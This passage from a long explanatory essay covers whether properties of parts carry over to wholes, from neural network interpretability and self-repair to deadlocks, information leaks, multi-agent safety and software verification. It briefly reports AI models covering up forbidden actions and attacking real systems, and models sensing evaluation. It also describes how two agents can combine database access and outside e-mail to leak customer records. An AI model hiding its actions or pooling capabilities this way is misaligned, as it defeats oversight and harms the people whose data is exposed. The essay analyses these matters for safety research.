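The proof is about measurements, so it doesn't rule out finding a backup by reading the weights. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, report some evidence that this is partly possible. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the verdict. They then turned these neurons' signal down in steps, from normal through neutral to reversed, rather than deleting it. A true backup, which switches on only when the main signal fails, would do nothing at first and then jump, but most of the downstream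 parts they tested changed steadily. Of 81 parts, 68 responded measurably, and 52 of those contributed more as the main signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three settings predicted those at two others with a typical error of 9% of each part's range.

On this account, the counterweights were operating all along and deletion only reveals them, without any part of the model detecting the damage. Ahmad and colleagues calculated from the weights alone how closely the main neurons' output matched what each downstream part reads. The closeness of the match predicted fairly well which parts would respond most (a rank correlation of 0.73), although not by exactly how much. If the rule holds generally, it will help the reductionist, because a person can calculate an interaction whose slope is known. Most of the evidence comes from one task with one-word answers, and from parts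 that the researchers chose because their outputs related to truth or falsity. But on the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that the researchers could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Reduced suppression can't fully explain the repair either. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads from the larger GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 points of repair, 0.51 of which came from the remaining parts contributing more. It also reports repair in another model after some weights were stored less precisely, so the effect isn't limited to deleting parts.

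Parts also interact in this way when nobody has damaged the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write as models process ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later, so the models had learned it. When a researcher finds a concept in one layer's output, the next layer may therefore erase it.

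Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that someone mapping a circuit mostly needs to know whether a part belongs in it, not its exact effect, and that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. Borderline parts are the most likely to be misclassified. The bigger danger is taking a small effect as proof that a part is unimportant.

### How much circuit tracing explains

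Ablation tests a part that someone has already chosen. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to find the parts and their connections together, for any prompt a researcher chooses. They first trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's neuron layers using features, of which only about a hundred are active for any one token. They then replaced the neurons with this network. For an 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was demanding because it left out tokens that the original had predicted with over 80% confidence, but a copy that differs half the time is still a poor guide to what a model will do.

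To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction wherever the copy's output differs from the original's. They also freeze the rescaling and the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each head copies from each earlier token. The copy now gives exactly the same scores as the original, and the features' effects on one another add up. The researchers can draw these effects as a graph.

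One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model correctly continued with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each of which promotes features for writing that word's first letter in the right position. These in turn promote a feature for writing "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already has an N.

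The corrections make the match exact but explain nothing, because they stand for whatever the features failed to capture. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, with a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then disturb features in the original model to check that the effects match the graph. The results generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

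The most important omission is how attention patterns form. Freezing these patterns is part of how the method obtains effects that add up, but they are one of the main ways in which parts interact. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight.

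Researchers have since worked on several of these gaps. Teams from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the graphs in an overview on Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes replacing GPT-2's attention patterns with features as well, although GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

Even with a perfect list of a model's features, a researcher could not tell from the weights alone which features affect each other. A model represents a very large number of features with a much shorter list of numbers, so features overlap, and the weights can appear to connect two that are unrelated. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner,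 Wu and Batson (2026) studied such connections in a model with a single layer.

Researchers still disagree about what the parts of a neural network are. Many turned from neurons to features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer made sense to people, but 99% to 100% did after improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons in language models are also predictable and that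 people can describe them concisely.

If this is right, researchers can study a model directly instead of relying on imperfect copies. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and he and Tigges work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Describing every neuron would also not explain how the neurons work together, as Hendrycks and Woodside warned about labelling neurons. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) adds in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field has no clear account of what counts as a circuit. Engineers searching a chip for an adder know what they are looking for, but researchers still disagree about what to look for in a neural network.

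### Is working upwards from the parts a mistake?

Dan Hendrycks, who helped bring the claim about parts and wholes into AI safety, has since used it against this whole line of research. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Large AI models are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of parts.
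2. Scientists understand such systems by studying their higher-level properties. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule.
3. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the unusual cases.
4. Unusual cases are often where the risks are.
5. More than a decade of work on neurons and circuits has produced almost nothing of lasting use.
6. Researchers should therefore put less effort into it and start from higher-level patterns instead.

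The weather example doesn't fully support Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they still analyse the atmosphere by its parts, at a well-chosen level, rather than starting from the climate as a whole. They divide it into boxes, often a few kilometres wide, and compute how each box affects its neighbours. In the Neuronpedia overview, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also compare AI models to living things, whose mechanisms nobody programmed, but they treat the comparison as a guide to studying models. Biology is a good precedent for partial explanation, since doctors treated diabetes with insulin long before anyone could describe everything insulin does in a cell.

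The premise about length does not distinguish between explaining a model and explaining one thing it did. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no paragraph could replace a terabyte of weights. If one could, a far smaller model would do the same work. But an operating system has millions of lines of code, and an engineer can still explain one crash in a paragraph. The acronym graph is similarly limited to explaining one thing a model did.

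Their point about unusual cases is much harder to answer. A partial explanation covers the common patterns first, and the dangerous behaviour may lie outside the part it covers. They cite a DeepMind study of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, in which researchers took months to find a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Circuit tracing has the same weakness, since a correction term could contain what a safety researcher most needs to know. A method that catches some problems is still worth having, as defenders can reply, but they can't use it to certify that a model has no others.

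Methods for understanding neural networks from their parts had a poor record up to 2025. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly decided a model's answer, but its output barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values. Sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a model's activity, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. These failures are only moderate evidence about future methods, and the work on neurons and much of the work on self-repair are newer than Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. The best of this newer work has mostly shown why earlier methods misled people, which is progress, but not yet the kind that would satisfy Hendrycks and Hiscott.

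The article favours representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. It argues that single components must reveal little, because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. The self-repair experiments support that observation but weaken the conclusion drawn from it. Removing a layer can reveal little about what the layer does because other parts compensate, and researchers learned this by measuring the parts. Representation engineering also looks inside the model, and features are patterns across many neurons too, so the two approaches are closer than the article's title suggests. Their supporters mainly disagree about whether anyone needs to trace how one pattern produces the next.

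### What the laboratories now prioritise

Two leading laboratories have moved partway towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised when it was being tested, in which steering, which simply adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity, had worked better than more complex methods. The DeepMind team now judges its methods by their performance on measurable safety-related tasks and no longer aims for complete understanding.

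Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at several levels of abstraction. As part of the second kind of work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. The tool can reveal an intermediate step in the model's reasoning without a map of the circuit that produced it.

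Lindsey's reasons support continuing to look inside models. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more of how it reaches its answers. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

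The change at Anthropic is fairly strong evidence that full decomposition was not producing what safety work needed, because the team had committed more to it than almost anyone. It is weaker evidence that full decomposition will never work, since a team that wants results within 18 months would set aside a ten-year project even if it expected the project to succeed.

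## Which properties carry over from parts to wholes

Engineers who can't explain how a whole system works may still be able to prove that it has a particular property, such as never crashing. The proof is much easier if the property carries over from the parts, because engineers can then check the parts one at a time.

A property is composable if a whole is sure to have it whenever all its components have it. In symbols, a property P is composable under a way of joining components, written ⊕, if for all components a and b:

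P(a) and P(b) together imply P(a ⊕ b)

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses essentially this definition for groups of AI agents, which are language models that act by running programs and other tools. One counterexample shows that a property isn't composable, but it doesn't show how often the property fails to carry over.

| Property of each component | Way of joining them | Does the whole have it? |
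|---|---|---|
| Consists only of copper | Pressing them together | Yes |
| Weighs under a kilogram | Pressing them together | Not always |
| Always finishes | Running one after the other | Yes |
| Always finishes | Letting each call the other | Not always |
| Type-safe | Compiling them with every call checked | Yes |
| Never deadlocks | Running them at once with shared locks | Not always |

Mass carries over in the sense that a machine's mass is the sum of its parts' masses. "Weighs under a kilogram" is not composable, since two 600-gram parts weigh 1.2 kilograms together, but anyone who knows the two masses can still predict the total. So a property that isn't composable may be easy to work out from the parts, even though checking that each part has it isn't enough.

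Type safety is a useful composable property in everyday programming. Many languages give every value a type, such as number, text or date. A compiler, which translates source code for the machine, checks that each module handles its values according to their types and that every call between modules passes values of the types the called module expects. If all these checks succeed, the program will never, for instance, try to multiply two pieces of text. This guarantee holds only if the language's design is sound, all the modules use the same declarations, and no module switches the checks off.

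The hotel program would pass these checks because both modules use the same date type for the end date. If the programmers had declared separate types for "last night" and "departure morning", the compiler would have rejected the code connecting the modules.

### Two processes and two locks

A deadlock occurs when processes (running programs) wait for each other forever. Suppose a bank's software puts a lock on each account, so that only one process can change the account at a time. A transfer needs the locks of both accounts. Process 1 moves money from account A to account B, and process 2 moves money from B to A. Each takes the lock of the paying account first, then the other lock, and releases both when it finishes.

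Either process always finishes if it runs alone. If they run at once, this can happen:

| Step | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes lock A | |
| 2 | | Takes lock B |
| 3 | Asks for lock B and waits | |
| 4 | | Asks for lock A and waits |

Neither process will release its lock until it gets the other's, so both wait forever. Each process works correctly by itself, and even testing them together may not reveal the fault. If each makes one transfer a second at random moments, and a microsecond passes between taking the first lock and requesting the second, they will deadlock about once every six days.

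The usual way to prevent deadlock is to number all the locks and require every process to take them in ascending order. In a deadlock, processes wait in a circle, each for a lock that the next one holds. Under the rule, a process only ever waits for a lock with a higher number than any it already holds, so the numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to the first one, which is impossible.

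If every process takes numbered locks in increasing order, the group can't deadlock over locks, and programmers can check this rule one process at a time. The rule replaces freedom from deadlock, which doesn't carry over from parts to wholes, with a stricter property that does. Because it is stricter, it forbids some harmless programs, such as one that takes lock B before lock A when no other process uses A. It also requires everyone to agree on one numbering for the whole system.

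### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

The philosopher William Wimsatt worked out what it takes for a property of a system to be nothing more than the sum of its parts' contributions. Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity*, gives four conditions:

- Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, makes no difference to the property.
- Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property, not its kind.
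- Taking the system apart into groups of parts and putting it back together makes no difference.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in ways that affect the property.

Mass meets all four conditions for practical purposes. Volume fails at least one, since half a litre of water and half a litre of pure alcohol make about 3% less than a litre when mixed. The speed of the small database fails the last condition, because adding an index improved it more when transactions were on.

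Whether a property meets the conditions depends on how someone divides the system. If someone pours the water and alcohol mixture into two glasses, the volumes in the glasses add up to the volume of the whole, but the separate volumes of the water and the alcohol don't. Wimsatt therefore recommends using the conditions to choose between possible divisions. In a later article, Wimsatt warns that people easily mistake a property for an additive one because they have used an approximation or extrapolated from one division to another.

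Wimsatt calls any failure of these conditions emergence, which makes emergence very common and not at all mysterious. Even the staircase light with two switches is emergent by this standard. Reductionists can accept emergence in this sense because, as Wimsatt argues, a property can depend on how the parts are organised and still be fully explained by the parts and their organisation.

### Nearly decomposable systems

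Few interesting properties meet all four conditions exactly, yet scientists and engineers constantly study parts separately and get good results. The best-known explanation is in Simon's 1962 article. *Complex systems* (2011) summarises his idea of a fully decomposable system as one whose behaviour is the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts. Real systems are rarely like this, but many are nearly decomposable, which Simon defined as having weak but not negligible interactions among their subsystems.

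Simon's example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. Within a few hours, each room has settled to a nearly even temperature, but the rooms still differ. Over several days, the rooms even out too. Predicting the first few hours in one room therefore does not require knowing the temperatures in the other rooms, and predicting the following days requires only the average temperature of each room.

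An analyst can often treat a part as a unit because the other parts barely affect it over short periods, and over long periods it affects them only through a few totals or averages. Programmers aim for the same limited interaction when they divide a program into modules with narrow interfaces.

Simon also argued that such systems should be common, because stable subassemblies make complex things quicker to build. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each, and whose unfinished work falls apart whenever the telephone rings. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins these groups in tens, and then joins the ten results, which makes 111 small assemblies per watch. If the chance of a call is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus places about 2.3 million parts on average to finish one watch, and Hora about 1,200. The story explains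 why evolved and manufactured things have stable subassemblies, but not why interactions between the subassemblies should be weak.

Another of Simon's examples shows how much work testing parts separately can save. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations at random needs about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can confirm each setting before the others are right, and needs on average only 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all.

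Simon knew that some connections cut across a hierarchy and, according to the introduction to a reprint of his article, hoped that they would matter less, but they don't always. *Complex systems* gives the example of trade unions and business lobby groups, which influence governments and companies without being a subsystem of either. In a computer, all the programs on a processor may share one cache, and the Spectre attack used that connection. The connection only slightly affects ordinary programs, so an engineer predicting their results could reasonably have ignored it. But attackers look for the interactions that everyone else ignores, so near decomposability is much better evidence that a system will usually work than that it is secure.

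A selection effect may also make part-by-part study look more successful than it is, because its record consists mostly of systems on which it works. Simon remarked that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding, since analysing them would take more memory and computation than people have. Nobody designed trained neural networks to be nearly decomposable, and the attention heads that compensate for one another suggest that the networks often aren't decomposable in this way at the level of heads.

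### Secrets that leak when systems are connected

By the late 1980s, security researchers had a clear example of a property that fails to carry over from parts to wholes. They wanted to build secure computer networks out of secure computers and called a system secure if people with access only to its public outputs could learn nothing about its secret inputs. Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each meet a natural version of this definition and still leak a secret when connected.

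In a shortened version of McCullough's example, system A receives a secret bit, either 0 or 1. It sends a random bit to a partner over a private line, receives a bit from the partner, and publishes whether the sum of the three bits is odd or even. Outsiders see only "odd" or "even", and the random bit makes these equally likely whatever the secret is. System B has no secret of its own. It sends a random bit and receives a bit, both privately, and publishes whether their sum is odd or even. This also reveals nothing about the bit it received.

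When A and B are each other's partners, A's total consists of the secret and the two private bits, and B's consists of the two private bits alone. The published answers match if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1, so anyone who compares them learns the secret.

John McLean explained in the 1990s why this kind of property is hard to compose. An observer can tell whether a program crashed from one run. To tell whether it leaked, the observer has to compare that run with other possible runs and check whether the public would have seen the same thing with a different secret. Connecting two systems rules out some of those runs. When A stands alone and publishes "odd", the secret could be 0 or 1, depending on the private bits, but B's answer eliminates one of these possibilities.

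McLean also worked out which security properties still hold when systems are connected in different ways. McCullough's original property holds if information flows only from one system to the next, but not if it also flows back, as it does between A and B. McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, which holds in both cases. As with the numbered locks, engineers can get a guarantee about the whole by demanding more of each part, but this means rejecting some systems that would have been harmless.

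### Agents that are safe only apart

AI agents raise the same problem when each has some of the abilities needed to do harm. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "anyone with all of these capabilities can obtain that one". A set of capabilities is safe if it contains nothing forbidden after the rules have been applied until they add nothing new.

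Two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one, and an example with three capabilities proves it. Suppose f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> together give f. In a company, u<sub>1</sub> might be reading the customer database, u<sub>2</sub> sending e-mail to outsiders, and f sending customer records to outsiders. An agent with only u<sub>1</sub> can't reach f, and neither can an agent with only u<sub>2</sub>, but the two agents together can. This could not happen if every rule needed only one capability, because every capability the pair could reach would be reachable by at least one of them alone.

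Spera writes that the failure "is not a new mathematical observation". Logicians and security engineers have known about it for decades, for example from attacks that combine two harmless permissions into a dangerous one. Spera claims only the precise application to AI agents as new. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections in which agents used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. This shows that the theorem's condition is common, but not that dangerous combinations are, since most such steps are harmless, such as booking a flight, which needs both a price and a visa check.

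Despite the theorem, checking a particular team of agents against a complete list of the rules takes time roughly proportional to the length of the list. Spera proves that identifying the smallest unsafe combinations is hard in general, but checking one team doesn't require finding all of them. The bigger practical problem is that nobody has a complete list of what capable agents can do with each other's help.

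Franco and Gershenson give an example of four agents that are each safe alone, although a message from one can make another dangerous. Agent α<sub>1</sub> sends its partner the number 1 and stops, and α<sub>2</sub> sends the number 2. Agent β<sub>1</sub> does something dangerous if it receives a 1 and otherwise stops, and β<sub>2</sub> responds in the same way to a 2.

In this example, there is also no list of approved agents that includes both members of every safe pair and on which any two agents are safe together. Such a list would have to include all four agents, because α<sub>1</sub> is safe with β<sub>2</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> is safe with β<sub>1</sub>, but α<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>1</sub> are unsafe together.

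A regulator could still keep every approved pair safe by refusing to approve any β agent, but this would ban some safe pairs. The regulator could also have caught β<sub>1</sub> by testing it with messages. It counts as safe alone only because Franco and Gershenson define "alone" as receiving no messages. Such a test is easy for agents that respond to a single number, but nobody can try every message on agents that read ordinary language.

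### Wentworth's argument about interpretability and alignment

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that three properties people want from AI systems are not composable, meaning that they don't carry over from parts to wholes. One of them is interpretability. Wentworth understands roughly how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network on top, but he still doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network.

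Being a mere tool also doesn't necessarily carry over from parts to wholes. Transistors and wires don't pursue goals or try to deceive anyone, but if it is possible to build an AI that does, people will build it out of transistors and wires.

Wentworth then asks whether an organisation of aligned agents, which want what the people they serve want, would itself be aligned. He concedes that it probably would be if the agents were capable enough. They could model one another, predict the results of their combined actions and, being aligned, choose actions that made the whole organisation behave well. Agents with limited abilities can't do this. No employee of a large company can model the whole company, and large numbers of people can coordinate only through very short messages. Well-meaning people can therefore form an organisation that does things none of them would endorse. Experiments with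 groups of people and of AI agents test how often this happens.

Wentworth criticizes the common strategy of dividing a hard problem into pieces small enough to check. Some researchers have suggested hiring thousands of people to interpret one small circuit each, or splitting a task among many weak AI agents that humans can supervise. Wentworth replies that he could supervise a single logic gate perfectly, but that supervising every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program. As the number of pieces grows, more of the problem lies in putting them together.

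The logic is sound, since one counterexample refutes the claim that a property always carries over. But a reductionist can object to the example about interpretability that a trained network also depends on billions of weights nobody ever understood, so it isn't a case of joining parts that somebody already knew how to interpret. Wentworth could answer that each weight is only a number by which the network multiplies another number, which is as easy to understand as a transistor. People know what every weight does but lack the concepts to say what the weights do together.

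One reader agreed that the argument holds in the extreme case but thought it weakens in less extreme ones. A system of only a few components, all aligned, is more likely to be aligned as a whole, and a system with just one component is aligned if that component is. Good interfaces, with few odd interactions, might let people build quite large systems that don't go badly wrong. The reader suggested that people who hope to answer hard questions with large trees of human helpers are assuming that ordinary language is a good interface. Wentworth found this surprising because he considers language an obviously leaky and lossy interface.

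Both accept that alignment isn't composable in general, so their real disagreement is probably about how good the available interfaces are and how many parts a useful system needs. Wentworth's concession fits the pattern of the numbered locks. His capable agents succeed because each one wants the whole organisation to behave well and can work out what that requires, which is a much stronger property than behaving well alone.

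### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can often prove that a system works without running all of it, even when the property they care about isn't composable. The method, assume-guarantee reasoning, dates from around 1980. For each component, the engineer writes down a guarantee about what it will do and the assumptions about its surroundings on which the guarantee depends. The simplest rule for two components, M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>, is:

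1. M<sub>1</sub> guarantees A in any surroundings.
2. M<sub>2</sub> guarantees G if its surroundings satisfy A.
3. Therefore M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> together guarantee G.

In the hotel program, M<sub>1</sub> is the stay module and M<sub>2</sub> is the billing module. G is that the bill charges for every night of the stay, and A is that the end date is the morning the guest leaves. The billing module satisfies step 2, but the stay module fails step 1 because it returns the date of the last night. The proof therefore fails at the module that contains the fault, and an engineer who attempted it would have found the mistake without running the program. If the stay module returned the date of departure, both steps would succeed and the bill would be right for every stay.

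Combining components' guarantees can fail when each guarantee depends on the other. Suppose a shop's dispatch module guarantees that it will eventually send the goods if the payment module eventually charges the customer, and the payment module guarantees that it will eventually charge the customer if the dispatch module eventually sends the goods. If neither module ever does anything, both guarantees hold because neither condition is met. An engineer who used each guarantee to satisfy the other's condition would wrongly conclude that the goods must eventually be sent.

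Reasoning that looks circular is sometimes valid. Suppose two modules exchange numbers, and each is guaranteed to send a next number of at most 10 as long as every number it has received so far was at most 10. If both start with numbers no larger than 10, their second numbers must also be at most 10, then their third, and so on. This argument works because each guarantee depends only on earlier steps, so it never assumes its own conclusion. It doesn't work for the dispatch and payment modules, because they guarantee that something will eventually happen, which provides no earlier step to reason from.

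The method can also handle Spera's two agents. The specification of the agent that reads the customer database could include the assumption that no agent it shares data with can send e-mail to outsiders. The other agent violates this assumption, so an engineer who checks it first will not connect them. Spera distinguishes the theorem from assume-guarantee reasoning because neither agent breaks its own guarantee, but that only shows that someone has to write down the right assumption.

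Assume-guarantee reasoning requires people to state their assumptions and check them, but it can't supply an assumption that nobody thought of, such as that instructions a processor runs speculatively and then discards leave no readable traces. It also requires components whose guarantees someone can prove, which is realistic for an ordinary program but not yet for most of what people want from a large language model.

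### What a proof about a part covers

Proofs about ordinary programs have recently become much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it vast numbers of semi-random inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

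Each OSS-Fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to part of a library and checks for a crash. Claude expressed each test's expected result as a mathematical statement about the compiled program, then wrote a proof that it holds for every input up to a limit. Rocq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, confirmed each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's report on the project (2026), Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in the widely used libexpat library that let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

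EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the conditions under which the proofs hold, and the gaps in their coverage follow from those conditions.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| 239 chosen entry points | Code that these entry points never reach |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong answers that cause none of these |
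| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A program with a single thread of execution | Deadlocks and race conditions between threads |
| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux | Versions compiled for other processors, and faults in real hardware |

There are more than 10<sup>150,000,000</sup> possible inputs under 64 MB, far too many to test. For the chosen entry points and the modelled machine, the proofs cover all of them, so an attacker cannot find one that violates the proven properties.

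A guarantee about a library does not automatically extend to the programs that use it. The test program calls the library's functions in a particular order and gives them valid blocks of memory. The proof does not cover an application that calls them in another order or passes a block it has already freed. In terms of assume-guarantee reasoning, Claude has proved the library's guarantee, but the application's programmers still have to show that they meet its assumptions. Proofs of this kind would not have helped the hotel either, because its two modules send the wrong bill without ever crashing. Claude also proved something stronger, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to its written standard. Such a proof can rule out wrong answers, at least where the standard specifies the right ones.

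Even when the parts of a system have been proved correct, the connections between them are an obvious place for faults to remain. The Ethereum Foundation has reviewed machine-checked proofs for SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. SP1's developers proved statements about its individual software units, called chips, but assumed that the "bus" binding those statements together was correct. The review lists this assumption among those that go beyond the standard ones. An error in the bus could make the whole system wrong even if every proof about a chip were right, though the assumption doesn't imply that the bus has such an error.

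Faults can also lie in code that a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error found by running a verified version of zlib on many test inputs. The error was in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. Every Lean program needs this supporting code to run, but the proof covered only zlib. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about such proofs but complains that people mean many different things when they call a system verified.

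Proofs can also extend across several levels of a system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified the software that encrypts messages in Signal, a messaging app. The proofs connect the encryption protocol's security guarantees, such as keeping past messages secret after a later break-in, to the unmodified machine code, closing a gap that separate proofs about the protocol and the code would have left. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checks. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves, and people have to make sure those lines are correct.

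## Software failures that no single component explains

Few programs come with proofs like those for Signal's encryption code, so most programmers rely on tests. A unit test runs one component alone and compares its output with the expected result. An integration test runs several components together. Most components call others, and in a unit test the programmer replaces these with stubs, stand-ins that return prepared answers. *Unit, Component and Integration Testing* (2005), which reproduces definitions by the testing expert Boris Beizer, also allows simulators or components the tester already trusts as replacements.

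In the hotel program, the programmer who wrote the billing module would test it with a stub in place of the stay module. The programmer would build the same reading of "end date" into the stub as into the billing module, so for three nights from 3 June the stub would return 6 June. The billing module would charge for three nights and pass the test, although the real stay module returns 5 June.

A passing unit test shows that a component gives the right output for one input when a stub stands in for its surroundings. Engineers who rely on that result in the full system assume that the real surroundings will send similar inputs, give similar answers and respond about as quickly. Those who use assume-guarantee reasoning write such assumptions down, but the assumptions usually go unstated when a test uses a stub.

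Hillel Wayne's deliberately provocative *Unit Tests Aren't Tests* argues that unit tests are part of development, not testing, because people want to know whether the program works, and most of its complexity lies in how its units fit together. Wayne calls the idea insane. The claim goes too far, since a component that gives wrong answers by itself will usually spoil the whole program, and unit tests find such faults with little effort.

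### Enough testing for the parts, too little for the whole

In the 1980s the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker stated two axioms about when a program has had enough testing. Testers call a set of tests adequate if it meets some criterion, such as running every path through the code, where a path is one complete sequence of choices from start to finish. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, quotes both axioms, which in plainer words are:

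- Anticomposition: there are programs P and Q, and a set of tests, such that the tests are adequate for P and the values P passes on are adequate for Q, but the tests are not adequate for P followed by Q.
- Antidecomposition: there is a program with a component Q, and a set of tests adequate for the program, such that the values reaching Q during those tests are not adequate for Q.

Suppose one part of a booking program sets the number of nights to charge for, which is zero if a voucher covers the stay. The next part prints a receipt and, if the guest wants it itemised, divides the total by the number of nights charged. Two tests, one using a guest with a voucher and a plain receipt and the other a paying guest with an itemised receipt, run both paths through each part. But the whole program has four paths, and neither test covers a guest with a voucher who wants an itemised receipt, which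 makes the program divide by zero. With 20 such parts in a row, two tests could still run every path through each part, but the program would have over a million paths.

Those two tests would be adequate for the whole program under a weaker criterion, such as running every branch at least once. *Properties of Criteria*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, treats this as a reason to reject such criteria, because they do not provide for testing how pieces of a program interact.

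The slides illustrate antidecomposition with a program that reads two numbers and passes them to a general sorting routine. Tests can be adequate for this program without sorting more than two items, so they provide little evidence that the routine would work if reused on a list of a thousand. Reuse of this kind contributed to the loss of Ariane 5, whose software had worked on Ariane 4.

Rosenblum accepts the axioms but thinks they are of limited use. They state only that such programs exist, so they describe the worst case, not the usual one. They also cover only pieces of code that run one after another, which is a poor model of modules that call each other. He instead defines a component's tests as adequate for a particular program if they cover every category of input that the program can send to the component. The same tests may then be adequate for one program and not for another. This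 definition is better, but a tester needs to know the rest of the system to apply it, and a company that sells a component to strangers lacks that knowledge.

### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Tests and proofs of components mostly concern reliability, which safety engineers distinguish from safety. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, most likely because the software treated a false signal from the leg sensors as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of a touchdown signal so that the lander would not tip over. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it.

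*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) presents this as an accident in which the legs and the software both performed correctly. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system. An inspector can judge whether a valve is reliable by examining it alone, but not whether the plant is safe, because that depends on what happens elsewhere when the valve opens.

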